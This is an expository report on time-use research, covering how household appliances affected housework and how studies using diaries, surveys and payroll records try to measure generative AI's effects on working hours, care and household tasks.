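| Full-time housewives (Vanek) | 1920s to 1960s | Little change |
| Women aged 18 to 64 (Ramey) | 1900 to 1965 | About 6 fewer |
| Women aged 18 to 64 (Ramey) | 1965 to 2005 | About 12 fewer |
| Men aged 18 to 64 (Ramey) | 1900 to 2005 | About 13 more |
| Whole population (Ramey) | 1900 to 2005 | Slightly more |

Vanek and Ramey can both be right. Cowan puts housework at 50 to 60 hours a week for full-time housewives and about 35 for wives with full-time jobs. The share of married women in the workforce rose from about 25 percent in 1950 to 50 percent in 1980. If housewives had done 55 hours a week and other wives 35 throughout that period, the average for all married women would have fallen from 50 hours to 45, even though neither group's hours had changed.

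The makeup of the housewife group also changed, as it did for students in the homework example. Women with small children had the most housework and were probably the least likely to take a job. As other women took jobs, housewives' average hours could stay level even if each housewife did less than she would have a generation earlier.

Women's weekly housework fell by about 18 hours and men's rose by 13, so the average for working-age adults must have fallen. The average for the whole population still rose slightly, probably because children, who do little housework, made up a larger share of the population in 1900. For example, if adults do 25 hours a week, children do 3, and adults are 60 percent of the population, the average is 16.2 hours. If adults cut their housework to 23 hours but become 75 percent of the population, the average rises to 18.0.

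Whether housework time fell also depends on which activities are counted. Daminger points out that time spent on cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly fell over the century, and that the decline disappears only when the total includes tasks such as shopping, childcare and managing money. In *Housework now takes much less time*, Jonathan Gershuny and Teresa Harms found a similar pattern among rural American women across 85 years. Time on cooking and cleaning kept falling, while time on childcare and shopping rose and offset part of the decline.

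Gershuny and Harms could also check whether the women had changed, because the original diaries, collected by the US Department of Agriculture, carried names and addresses. They traced more than 93 percent of the diarists in the 1920 or 1930 census and compared their families and jobs with those of later women. Differences in family makeup and paid work explained only a minority of the shift. They attribute most of it to changes in how women with similar families and jobs spent their time, which they think partly reflect labor-saving technology. The role of technology is their interpretation, because the calculation doesn't show what caused those changes.

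### Time and output

Diaries record how long people spend on laundry but not how much they wash. According to Cowan, housewives averaged 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s, housewives were washing roughly ten times as much by weight as their mothers had. Even if the weight had only doubled by 1964, the time per pound would have fallen by 47 percent while weekly hours rose.

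A task can therefore be partly automated even if the minutes people spend on it don't change. Washing machines took over the scrubbing and wringing, and people used the time this freed to have cleaner clothes, which is expansion rather than displacement.

How much time the machines saved depends on how much laundry the analyst assumes. Take the case in which the amount doubled:

- The 1925 laundry would have taken 3.1 hours at the 1964 speed, a saving of 2.7 hours.
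- The 1964 laundry would have taken 11.6 hours at the 1925 speed, a saving of 5.4 hours.

The second figure overstates the machine's benefit to the housewife, because few people would have washed twice as much by hand. Surveys that ask workers how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI produce the same kind of figure, so they can show large time savings even if nobody works shorter hours.

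The reason standards rose is also uncertain. Appliances spread while the public was learning more about hygiene, and Daminger knows of no proof that one caused the other. Families might have wanted cleaner clothes anyway, in which case the washing machine spared women many hours at a washboard. Or the machine itself might have raised expectations, creating some of the work it was used for. The diaries would look the same in either case. Counts of loads washed or meals cooked would at least show how much output had grown, and counts of reports written or lessons prepared would do the same for work done with AI.

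### Comparing homes with and without appliances

Gershuny and John Robinson disputed Vanek's conclusion, arguing that domestic technology significantly cut women's routine housework between 1965 and 1985. But for decades, researchers on both sides did not know which households owned which appliances. Vanek, Gershuny and Robinson all used the year as a stand-in for ownership, because more homes had appliances in later years.

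*Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) compared the housework of people who had each appliance with that of people who did not. It used the 1997 Australian Time Use Survey, which combined a 48-hour diary with a household questionnaire that included an inventory of appliances. Women who had an appliance rarely did less unpaid work than women who did not, and with some appliances they did more. The division of housework between women and men also differed little between households with and without the appliances. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Social Trends, 1999* reported from the same survey that, even among couples with similar hours of paid work, women did 3 hours 46 minutes of domestic work a day and their partners 2 hours 30 minutes.

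Gershuny replied the same year in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). He argued that Bittman, Rice and Wajcman had mistaken differences between people for changes in people's behavior over time. Suppose, for example, that half of all families are small and half are large, and that a washing machine cuts laundry time by 30 percent for everyone who buys one.

| | Small families | Large families |
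|---|---|---|
| Weekly laundry by hand | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Weekly laundry with a machine | 3.5 hours | 7 hours |
| Share who own a machine | 20% | 80% |

Families that own a washing machine average 6.3 hours of laundry a week, compared with 6.0 for those without one, because most owners are large families. This comparison makes the machine appear to add 18 minutes a week. But the average across all families has fallen from 7.5 hours before anyone owned a machine to about 6.2 now.

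An analyst could correct the problem in this example by comparing families of the same size, but it is much harder to adjust for differences that the survey did not measure, such as how clean people like their homes. IZA World of Labor's *Determinants of housework time* notes that wealthier households tend to have larger homes, which take longer to clean, and can more easily afford machines. People with a lot of housework also have more reason to buy an appliance. Gershuny grants that Bittman, Rice and Wajcman knew of the problem but thinks they failed to avoid it.

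His objection defeats the claim that appliances create housework, but it does not show that they save time, because the hidden differences could also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. For example, a family that can afford a dishwasher may also pay a cleaner, and so do less housework for reasons unrelated to the dishwasher. As with television, owners can also affect non-owners. If washing machines raise standards for a whole street, families without one will wash more by hand to keep up.

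More recent studies have the same difficulty. *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt* (Assaad and Ragab, 2026) used 24-hour diaries from a 2023 survey that also recorded what each household owned. Married women in homes with a stove spent less time on cooking, cleaning and other chores. Results for the other appliances were mixed, and some went in an unexpected direction. Only 1.7 percent of households had a dishwasher and 97.9 percent had a refrigerator, which in each case left few households to compare with the rest.

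The stove result is less secure because it depends on the 5.5 percent of households without a stove, which probably differ from the rest in many ways. Owning a stove was also linked to time spent on every kind of chore, including shopping and household accounts, which a stove has no obvious way to shorten. This suggests that the link partly reflects other differences between the households. Assaad and Ragab adjusted for many characteristics but acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain.

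An appliance can also change who does the work. Vu (2016), in *Home appliances and gender gap of time spent on unpaid housework*, studied 36,480 Vietnamese couples. In homes with a gas cooker, wives did 3.8 minutes more housework a day than otherwise similar wives without one, and husbands did 1.8 minutes less. Vu suggests that husbands no longer had to collect and chop firewood, while wives may have cooked more dishes per meal. Cowan had written of American stoves that "the labor that they saved was male." The size of the effect is uncertain. The data come from stylized questions about the past year, and the result depends on the model. The figures above imply that the gap between spouses widened by 5.6 minutes a day, but a second model, which compares spouses within the same home, gives 16.9.

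Analysts of the AI questions planned for ATUS could make the same mistake, because parents with a lot to plan may be more likely to use AI.

### Did appliances free women for paid work?

In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argued that appliances mainly affected paid work. In their model, which is based on Becker's theory of time allocation, each family decides whether to buy the new machines and whether the wife takes a job. As the machines become cheaper, more families buy them, housework takes less time and more wives take jobs. In the model, this accounts for more than half of the twentieth century's rise in married women's employment. Coyle and colleagues still say that appliances enabled women to work outside the home.

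The model shows that cheaper machines could have had this effect. Testing whether they did is difficult, because a wife with a job also has more money to buy a washing machine. Assaad and Ragab review several attempts to get around this problem. Daniele Coen-Pirani and colleagues predicted married women's ownership of an appliance from the share of single women in the same state who owned it. They reasoned that this share would reflect local appliance costs rather than married women's decisions about work. Their results supported the idea that appliances raised employment.

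Munro later applied the method to Brazilian data from 1991 to 2010 and got a similar result for washing machines. When he substituted televisions in the analysis, the apparent effect on women's employment was much the same. Televisions don't do housework, so the method was probably measuring something else, such as the prosperity of places where many people own appliances. The test is easy to run and would work for AI too. An analyst who finds that AI use is associated with shorter working hours can check whether an unrelated new product gives the same result.

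The most persuasive evidence for Greenwood's side comes from a Chinese program that gave households rebates on appliances. Tewari and Wang found that it increased ownership, reduced housework and raised women's participation in paid work, with women making most of the adjustment. The rebates led people to buy appliances for a reason largely unrelated to how much housework they already did. But appliances may have had a different effect in the United States decades earlier.

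The American dates fit the theory only loosely. By 1941, 52 percent of households owned a washing machine or could use one in their building, and by 1960, 70 percent of homes had a vacuum cleaner. Yet Ramey's estimates imply that women's household production fell about three times as fast per year after 1965 as before. Families may have taken decades to change their habits. Taking jobs may also have reduced women's housework more than having less housework led them to take jobs, because a woman who works all day has to leave some housework undone. Cowan thinks most wives took jobs because they needed the money, and that the machines made it bearable to do both paid work and housework.

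Some accounts give a far larger fall in housework. *Fridges and washing machines liberated women* (2009) reports the economist Emanuela Cardia's figures of 58 hours a week in 1900 and 18 in 1975. These match estimates by Stanley Lebergott that cover only meals, laundry and cleaning. The 40-hour drop is more than twice what Ramey found for women over the whole century.

Cardia claims that running water mattered more than any appliance. A quarter of American households had running water in 1890 and 83 percent in 1950. Studies from other countries make the claim plausible. A 2022 review cited by Assaad and Ragab found that better water supplies saved households an average of nearly 76 minutes a day, though individual estimates ranged from less than a minute to three and a half hours.

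Medicine may have mattered too. Before antibiotics and vaccines, a child with measles might need a month of care at home, and pneumonia could mean six months in bed. Cowan argues that a mother could hardly hold a full-time job while nursing her family through such illnesses. Running water, electricity, vaccines and washing machines all reached American homes within a few decades of one another, so a fall in women's unpaid work over that period does not show which of them caused it. An analyst with only the diaries and washing machine sales figures could easily have credited the machines with time that antibiotics saved.

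## Paid work and the problem of attributing change to AI

Generative AI reached workplaces while employers were calling people back to the office, interest rates were rising and the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. Any of these could have changed how long people work, so a change in average working time is weak evidence about AI. To isolate AI's effect, researchers compare occupations whose tasks AI can do with occupations where it can do very little. The most detailed study of this kind to use time diaries found that AI lengthened the working week, but the estimated increase seems too large to be plausible. Workers who describe their own use of AI mostly report modest time savings, and Danish payroll records show almost no change in hours.

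### Comparing occupations before and after a date

The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed. The table gives invented weekly working hours for the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 38.0 | 39.0 | +1.0 |
| Less exposed occupations | 34.0 | 33.5 | −0.5 |

effect = (39.0 − 38.0) − (33.5 − 34.0) = 1.5 hours

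Comparing changes in hours removes lasting differences between the groups, such as managers working longer than barbers. Subtracting the less exposed group's change removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as a weak economy. The result is a relative change, and an analyst could not tell from the final figure alone that a third of the 1.5 hours here comes from less exposed workers working less.

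Reading the 1.5 hours as AI's effect requires three assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without AI, hours in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe 2023 without AI, but analysts can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years.
- **An unaffected comparison group.** AI did not change hours in the less exposed occupations. This fails if, for example, clerks who lose their jobs to AI compete with delivery drivers for shifts.
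- **Stable groups.** Each occupation contains the same kinds of people in both years. ATUS interviews different people each year, so analysts can't follow anyone who leaves.

The last assumption matters most when AI destroys jobs. If part-timers lose their jobs first, average hours among the remaining workers rise even though total hours of human work in the occupation fall. The average rose in the same way for the students in the homework example.

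### Scoring an occupation's exposure

The method also needs a way to rank occupations by exposure to AI. Researchers have built exposure scores from several kinds of evidence, and Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* describes newer scores that use companies' own chat data.

| Evidence | How researchers build the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Link the abilities a job requires to progress in AI applications such as image recognition | Older versions predate generative AI |
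| Patents | Compare AI patents with descriptions of a job's tasks | Many patented inventions never reach a workplace |
| Task ratings | Ask a language model which tasks ChatGPT could speed up | The ratings are predictions of use |
| Chat logs | Match real conversations with an AI product to job tasks | The logs cover one company's users |

For their long-run analysis, Jiang and colleagues built a score for each occupation from the most cited 1 percent of US AI patents granted each year from 2000 to 2023, about 9,000 in total. An OpenAI model rated, from 1 to 10, how much each patent overlapped with each occupation's tasks, and labeled the patent a complement to the job, a substitute for it or neither. For retail salespeople, it rated a patent on recommending related products 7 and labeled it a complement, while a patent on verifying payments was rated 6 and labeled a substitute. They then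 added up five years of ratings for each occupation and converted the total into a percentile rank.

The paper compares these ratings with an older method that measures similarity between words. It reports a correlation of 0.51 in the main text but 0.83 in the appendix, so it is unclear how closely the two agree.

The patent score covers much more than chatbots. Product inspectors rank at the very top, alongside computer systems managers, and log graders are at the 65th percentile. Inspection and grading jobs probably score highly because of patents on cameras and sensors, and ChatGPT would hardly change them. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of ChatGPT with a different score, from researchers who had used a language model to judge which tasks people could do more effectively with ChatGPT.

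### The ChatGPT comparison

Jiang and colleagues used 8,148 ATUS diaries from 2022 and 2023. They left out the technology sector, because they wanted to study people who use AI instead of those who invent it, and multiplied each respondent's working hours on the diary day by seven to get a weekly figure. In simplified form, their equation is:

weekly hours = b × (exposure × after) + personal characteristics + occupation + state and industry that year + month + day of the week + chance

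"Exposure" is the occupation's percentile rank, and "after" is 1 for a diary from 2023 and 0 for one from 2022. The occupation term accounts for lasting differences between jobs, and the state and industry terms account for anything that changed for a whole state or industry in a given year. The coefficient b is then the extra change in weekly hours for each additional percentile of exposure.

Jiang and colleagues estimated b at 0.075. A rise of 50 percentiles in exposure, from the 25th to the 75th, was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week (0.075 × 50), or about 11 percent of the average, and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure.

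The estimate is statistically significant but very imprecise. Its standard error works out at about 1.5 hours, so the data are consistent with 0.9 to 6.6 extra hours. With so few diaries, only an estimate above about 2.9 hours could have been significant. If the true effect were one hour, a significant result would have overstated it roughly threefold.

### Why 3.75 hours is hard to believe

Few people used generative AI at work in 2023. Goldschlag cites a survey by Bick and colleagues from late 2024, in which about 27 percent of American workers had used it in the previous week. If the share of users in 2023 was 30 percentage points higher in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th, and only users changed their hours, they would have had to work 12.5 hours more a week to produce a gap of 3.75 hours. Colleagues of AI users might also have worked longer to keep up,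 but that effect would have to be very large.

The time people spent using the tools supports the same conclusion. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), adults under 65 used generative AI for between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their work hours from late 2024 to mid-2026. The lower figure is about 1.4 hours of a 35-hour week, well under half of the extra work that Jiang and colleagues attribute to AI a year earlier.

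National averages show no matching rise either. If the least exposed workers were unaffected and hours rose steadily with exposure, the average worker's week would have grown by nearly four hours in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of employers put the average private-sector workweek between 34 and 35 hours in both 2022 and 2023. The survey counts only paid hours, so it misses unpaid evening work, but an average increase of nearly four unpaid hours a week would be surprisingly large.

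These averages do not strictly contradict the result, because difference-in-differences measures only the gap between the two groups' changes in hours. More exposed workers could have gained 1.9 hours while less exposed workers lost 1.9. But then half of the gap would come from shorter hours in jobs that AI barely affects, and AI is unlikely to have caused that drop.

The test also includes only one year of data from before ChatGPT, so it can't show whether hours in the two groups had been moving together. They may not have been, because Goldschlag describes two studies, one of job postings and one of unemployment risk, which found that the decline in AI-exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release. A simple check would be to run the same equation on 2018 and 2019, as if ChatGPT had appeared between them. A large "effect" in those years would suggest that the method was picking up something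 other than ChatGPT's effect.

When Jiang and colleagues split their sample, the results were unstable. An interquartile increase in exposure was associated with almost nine extra hours a week in the occupations where generative AI best complements human work, and 4.5 in the others. Both estimates are larger than the 3.75 hours for the full sample. This can happen when each half has its own set of controls, but it also suggests that several hundred controls may be too many for 8,148 diaries.

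### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done at home, so the return to offices could change workers' diaries even if AI had no effect. Suppose Ruth worked at home in 2022 and spent 15 minutes between two sets of accounts putting in a load of laundry. She might well have reported it, and coders would have counted it as housework. In 2023 she is back at the office and spends those 15 minutes looking out of the window. Her diary would probably show uninterrupted work.

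This alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. If 10 percent of workers in exposed occupations returned to the office and each recorded an extra hour of work a day for this reason, the average would rise by 6 minutes a day, or half an hour over five days. But it could explain much of a smaller effect.

*Remote Work and Women's Labor Supply* (2025) shows how similar the research designs for studying remote work and AI can be. It uses census data to measure how much the chance of working from home changed in each occupation, then examines ATUS diaries for changes in paid work, childcare and household production. An analyst could include this measure and AI exposure in the same equation, and if the estimate for AI shrank sharply, remote work would be the better explanation. In their long-run analysis, Jiang and colleagues add controls for exposure to robots, routine work and offshoring,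 but not for remote work. They do report, however, that among highly exposed jobs their patent score rises with the potential for remote work.

The same problem affects research on employment. Goldschlag cites a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that work-from-home policies predicted declines in early-career hiring more reliably than AI adoption did.

The December 2025 draft by Jiang and colleagues ends with the 2023 diaries, but the 2024 and 2025 diaries are now available. A replication could compare 2023–2025 with three ordinary earlier years, such as 2018, 2019 and 2022. This would cut the standard error to roughly 0.9 hours and the minimum detectable change to about 2.5 hours a week. It could confirm or reject an effect as large as 3.75 hours, but it would still miss effects as small as those most workers report.

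### The estimate for 2004 to 2023

Jiang and colleagues also used about 124,000 diaries and the patent score to look for a longer-run relationship between exposure and weekly hours. The table shows the change in hours associated with an interquartile increase in exposure.

| Comparison | Work | Leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Between occupations | +2.25 | −1.55 |
| Between occupations, adjusting for robots, routine work and offshoring | +1.80 | −1.25 |
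| Within the same occupation over time | +1.15 | −0.95 |

The 2.25-hour figure comes mostly from comparing different kinds of jobs. Computer systems managers work longer than barbers for many reasons besides AI. Comparing each occupation with itself in other years removes such differences and cuts the estimate by half.

The 1.15-hour estimate is for a rise of 50 percentile points in the ranking, and few occupations can have moved that far. An occupation that rose by 10 points would have gained about 14 minutes a week. The estimate also can't show how AI's overall growth changed working time across the economy, because it relies on percentile ranks. The average raw score quadrupled over the period, but the median rank is the same every year.

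Within occupations, almost all the lost leisure came from activities away from screens, which fell by 0.9 hours a week. Time on television, games and recreational computing barely changed. Jiang and colleagues name socializing among the main losses, but their estimated loss of 0.2 hours is not statistically distinguishable from zero. More than half of the decline was in sleep, eating and personal care, though that estimate is only weakly significant. They count time on these activities as leisure only when it exceeds seven hours a day.

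They propose three reasons why AI might lengthen the working day.

**Higher productivity.** If AI helps people produce more per hour, an extra hour of work becomes more valuable to them and to their employers. Consistent with this, hours rose more steeply with a score that subtracts substitute patents from complementary ones than with the original score, and hourly wages were higher too. But the language model classified 77 percent of patent-occupation pairs as complementary, so the new score may add little to the original.

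**Closer monitoring.** AI makes it easier for employers to track effort, particularly at a distance. Among employees whose jobs could be done remotely, an interquartile increase in exposure to AI surveillance was associated with 2.2 more hours of work a week from 2020 onward. Bookkeepers like Ruth are among the most exposed. As a check, Jiang and colleagues looked at self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, and found no significant effect. But that check is almost worthless because it uses only 644 diaries, and the estimate is consistent with anything from about 19 fewer hours a week to 20 more.

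Workers who share in the gains from AI can afford more time off, while those with weak bargaining power may get more to do. The link between AI and longer hours disappeared in states and occupations with many vacancies per worker. Employees in jobs more exposed to AI also rated their employers slightly lower on the website Glassdoor, by 0.026 points on a five-point scale.

The evidence on bargaining power is the most interesting of the three because it identifies conditions under which AI would not lengthen the working day. All three explanations hold only if the longer hours are real and AI caused them.

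### What workers say they do with saved time

Surveys that ask workers directly do not rely on exposure scores. In one of the most careful, a Bank of Korea study, Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64 online between May 19 and June 17, 2025, and weighted the sample to match the Korean workforce. They asked for total hours at work and for hours actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time. Respondents then picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly time they spent on each. Respondents also rated their output against a level of 100 before they used AI.

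About 37 percent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. These users saved an average of 3.8 percent of their work time, or 1.4 percent when averaged across all workers. About half of the users saved no time, and less experienced workers saved more. Most of the savings came from a few tasks, and the task that saved a typical user the most time accounted for about 70 percent of that user's total.

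Suh and Oh's strongest evidence that workers took the time they saved mainly as leisure on the job is a correlation of only 0.008 between time savings and changes in output. But everyone's output could still have risen, even with a correlation this low. People also find it hard to put a number on their own output, and random errors in their answers would push the correlation toward zero.

The direct measure of leisure only partly supports the conclusion. Among users, the share of time at work spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. For someone who is at work 40 hours a week and works for 36 of them, a 3.8 percent saving in working time is about 82 minutes, and a 1.3-point rise in leisure is about 31 minutes. The added leisure would account for less than 40 percent of the saved time. The rest may have gone into shorter days or other tasks.

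American surveys are larger but collect less information about how workers use the time they save. In the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, 30 percent of people who had used AI at work in the previous week said it had saved them three hours or more, while 13 percent said it had saved no time or made their work take longer. If those who saved more than four hours averaged six, the mean saving was about two hours per user. Averaged over all workers, this is about 46 minutes a week, or 2 percent of a 38-hour week, close to the 2.16 percent in the quarterly series by Bick and colleagues.

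*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey that included 20,275 workers in summer 2026. A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Just 9 percent reported saving eight hours or more, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The researchers filled quotas from online panels instead of drawing a random sample, so they may have reached too many heavy computer users.

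In February 2026, half of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 13 percent used it daily, according to Gallup figures in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. By the third quarter, Gallup's figures had risen to 53 and 16 percent. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate. Time use diaries would miss this shift in how employees spend their working hours.

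One finding from Northeastern fits the idea that AI adds work. Among people who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66 percent said their employer had expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent of those who said only a few people used it. But demanding employers may be quicker to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused the difference.

Comparing individual users with non-users is just as risky. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to already hold good-quality jobs. In the Northeastern survey, 74 percent of workers with a graduate degree used AI at least monthly, compared with 30 percent of high school graduates. People with graduate degrees worked different hours from other workers long before ChatGPT, so a difference in hours between users and non-users may not be due to AI.

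### Danish payroll records

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, combines Danish workers' survey answers about AI with official records of their pay and hours. It covers about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, teaching and software development. They used difference-in-differences to compare workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't, which helps because an employer's policy depends less on a worker's own habits.

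Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. Yet the study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and it ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent, which is 22 minutes of a 37-hour week. This is much stronger evidence than the ChatGPT comparison by Jiang and colleagues, because the researchers knew who used AI and had far more precise data on hours. Its weakness is that payroll records leave out unpaid work, so they would show no change for a salaried Dane who started answering emails at night.

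Together, the worker surveys and the Danish records suggest that AI saved users a few percent of their time without changing their paid hours much. That time apparently went into more tasks or more slack within the same working day.

### Why slack counts as work in a diary

As Ruth's 260-minute afternoon showed, a diary can look the same whether saved time goes into more tasks or more slack. "Working" is a complete answer to the ATUS interviewer's question, and coders can't tell from it how hard she worked. Most people would also describe a slow half-hour at their desk as working, since they were at work, available and being paid.

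ATUS has a code for socializing and relaxing as part of a job, and it records a lunch break or a private phone call separately if the respondent mentions it. Analysts can also use the location column to count the minutes people spent at their workplace doing something other than work. This count is a useful check on the Korean result, but it includes only the breaks that people remember and think worth mentioning.

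Diaries therefore measure the length of the working day better than the amount of work done in it. AI could lengthen the day while reducing effort, for example if employees finish early but stay until their manager leaves. To separate the two, a survey would need a question like the one in Korea, which asked for working time excluding breaks and idle time. Answering it after the diary would take a few seconds.

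### Why job loss would appear first in monthly surveys

If AI eliminates jobs outright, the Current Population Survey should show it well before ATUS. Suppose employment falls by 2 percent. With about 60 percent of people in work, the employment rate drops by 1.2 percentage points. If the survey's 42,500 households contain about 85,000 adults, and the design effect is 1.5, a comparison of two months can detect a change of about 0.8 points. In ATUS, the same loss would reduce average working time by less than 4 minutes a day, about a quarter of the smallest change that two years of diaries can reliably detect. The Current Population Survey's monthly results also come out within weeks.

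Monthly surveys, like diaries, have difficulty showing whether AI caused a change in work. The Current Population Survey does not ask about AI, so researchers combine it with exposure scores, and Goldschlag finds that their results conflict. Some find little difference between more and less exposed workers. Others find lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in exposed occupations, whereas Jiang and colleagues found longer hours in diaries. The survey is also too small to follow narrow groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25. A study of payroll data from ADP, which has far more records, found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among exposed workers of that age.

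A study that finds no effect on jobs may be too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* tested this with Current Population Survey data. Its main estimates can't rule out that every hour of AI use translated into lost employment, assuming AI use rises in proportion to exposure. More precise jobs data would not be enough, because researchers also need to know how many hours people in each occupation use AI. The planned ATUS questions could help if they ask for minutes of use, although analysts would have to pool occupations into broad groups.

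When employment statistics show that people are working less, diaries can help show what they do with the time instead. A laid-off bookkeeper counts as unemployed in the monthly survey if she is looking for a job, and as out of the labor force if she has stopped looking. Her diary would show whether the hours she used to spend on accounts now go to job applications, her daughter, housework or television. Diaries also record work that payrolls miss, such as a report that a salaried employee finishes at home after dinner.

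## Care and housework

Americans spent an average of 2.0 hours a day on household activities in 2025 and 3.0 hours on paid work. Two large studies have examined how people use AI at home, one using Google's chat logs and the other using web browsing records. Neither measured time spent on care or housework, but together they suggest that AI is likely to change planning, shopping and paperwork before cooking or cleaning.

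### The 2025 baseline

The table converts the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages for people aged 15 and over into minutes a day.

| Activity | Everyone | Men | Women | Share who did it that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and washing up | 43 | 31 | 55 | 65% |
| Cleaning, laundry and other housework | 34 | 18 | 49 | 36% |
| Shopping for goods | 18 | 16 | 21 | 35% |
| Household management | 10 | 7 | 13 | 19% |
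| Care of children in the household | 22 | 14 | 29 | 17% |
| Care of adults in other households | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6% |

The childcare average is low because most people don't live with a young child. Adults living with a child under 6 averaged 2.3 hours a day of primary childcare (2.8 for women and 1.7 for men). In households where the youngest child was between 6 and 17, adults averaged 47 minutes. A falling birth rate would lower the average across the whole population even if each parent did as much as before, so analysts should look at parents separately.

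The 5.1 hours of secondary childcare reported earlier should not be added to the 2.3 hours, because they cover a different group, adults living with a child under 13. Primary and secondary childcare can also move in opposite directions. Adults with a child under 6 did less primary childcare at weekends than on weekdays (2.0 hours against 2.4) but far more secondary childcare (7.7 hours against 4.2).

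Eldercare is harder to find because it is spread over several activity codes. The 4 minutes in the table include favors for healthy adults of any age and leave out care for a parent who lives with the respondent. Interviewers ask about eldercare separately after the diary, and analysts should use those answers instead. Few people provide such care on a given day. If everyone who helped an adult in another household halved that time, the national average would fall by only 2 minutes.

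Time use at home usually changes slowly. Coyle and colleagues write that most detailed ATUS activities shifted by around five minutes over the two decades to 2024. That can only be true of the larger activities, because the survey divides the 1,440 minutes in a day among more than 400 activities, an average of less than four minutes each. A five-minute change in a single activity is therefore large, and one within three years would be unusually fast.

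ATUS could detect such a change in cooking. If the standard deviation of cooking time is 57 minutes, the minimum detectable change between two years is about 3.5 minutes. Changes in childcare are much harder to detect. If 900 diaries come from adults with a child under 6, and their primary childcare time has a standard deviation of 150 minutes, the minimum detectable change is about 24 minutes.

### When an AI tutor or a camera does part of the caring

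Suppose Ruth cooks for 45 minutes while her daughter does spelling at the kitchen table and asks her a question every few minutes. ATUS would record 45 minutes of food preparation and 45 minutes of secondary childcare. If the daughter asks an AI tutor instead a year later, ATUS would record the same times, because Ruth still cooks for 45 minutes with her daughter in her care. The same would be true if a younger child chatted to an AI toy while Ruth cooked. Neither child's own time would appear, because ATUS only interviews people aged 15 and over.

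Primary childcare time changes only if AI takes over something the parent would have named as the main activity. If an AI tutor replaced a mother's 30 minutes of homework help and she read a book beside her daughter instead, primary childcare would fall by 30 minutes and secondary childcare would rise by 30. Analysts could predict this shift and look for it in the data, though better children's television might produce the same pattern.

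The survey's rules also determine whether AI monitoring would change recorded childcare time. Secondary childcare counts only while the respondent is awake and at least one child under 13 is up, so a camera that watches a sleeping baby cannot change it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "keeping an eye on my son while he swam" as primary childcare. If that parent relied on a pool alarm and read instead, the time would become secondary childcare.

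Using sensors to monitor an older person could have a clearer effect on time use diaries. A woman who drives to her father's house every evening to check on him might stop going if a sensor alerts her when he falls. Her diary would no longer include the visit or the drive, and she probably wouldn't report glancing at her phone.

Robots could eventually save far more time than chatbots. Iscenko and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ekaterina Hertog and colleagues, who estimated that automation could save 50 to 60 percent of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work. For Americans, that would be at least an hour a day of household activities, a change ATUS would easily detect. But the estimate is a forecast that includes robots, and it doesn't show whether carers' hours have already changed. Iscenko and colleagues' classifier labeled about 82 percent of detailed ATUS activities as impossible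 to automate with current technology.

### Sorting Gemini conversations into diary categories

ATLAS, the Google project by Iscenko and colleagues, matches conversations with AI to the activity codes that ATUS uses for diaries. Its analysis of life at home draws on about 10 million conversations from two weeks in April 2026, in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search engine. The process is automatic:

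1. Software removes identifying details, and a Gemini model decides whether each conversation is part of someone's job. About 86 percent are not.
2. The model summarizes each conversation. Another program groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any cluster with fewer than 10 users.
3. A Gemini model reads a description of each cluster and picks one of the 17 major ATUS categories. It then picks a narrower category within that one, and finally a detailed activity.
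4. The researchers weight the results so that each product counts in proportion to its actual traffic.

To test the method, the researchers had Gemini write 2,751 conversations about known ATUS activities. The method put 73 percent of the resulting clusters in the right major category, 43 percent in the right intermediate category and 24 percent in the right detailed category. It often confused care for children in the household with care for other children. An ATUS coder knows which children live with the respondent, but someone asking a chatbot how to build a nest box with a ten-year-old rarely mentions whether the child lives with them.

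Three Google raters were more favorable and judged 92 percent of the detailed labels reasonable, but their task was easier because they saw each label first and only had to decide whether it was close enough. The major categories are fairly trustworthy, but a finding about one detailed activity needs support from other evidence.

Iscenko and colleagues then compared each activity's share of American non-work conversations with its share of Americans' waking time outside work. For government services and civic duties, the share of conversations was almost 20 times the share of time. That is little more than one order of magnitude, though Coyle and colleagues describe the gap as "several orders of magnitude". The ratio was more than seven for professional and personal services, such as banking and medical care, and nearly three for shopping. Education also had a larger share of conversations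 than of time.

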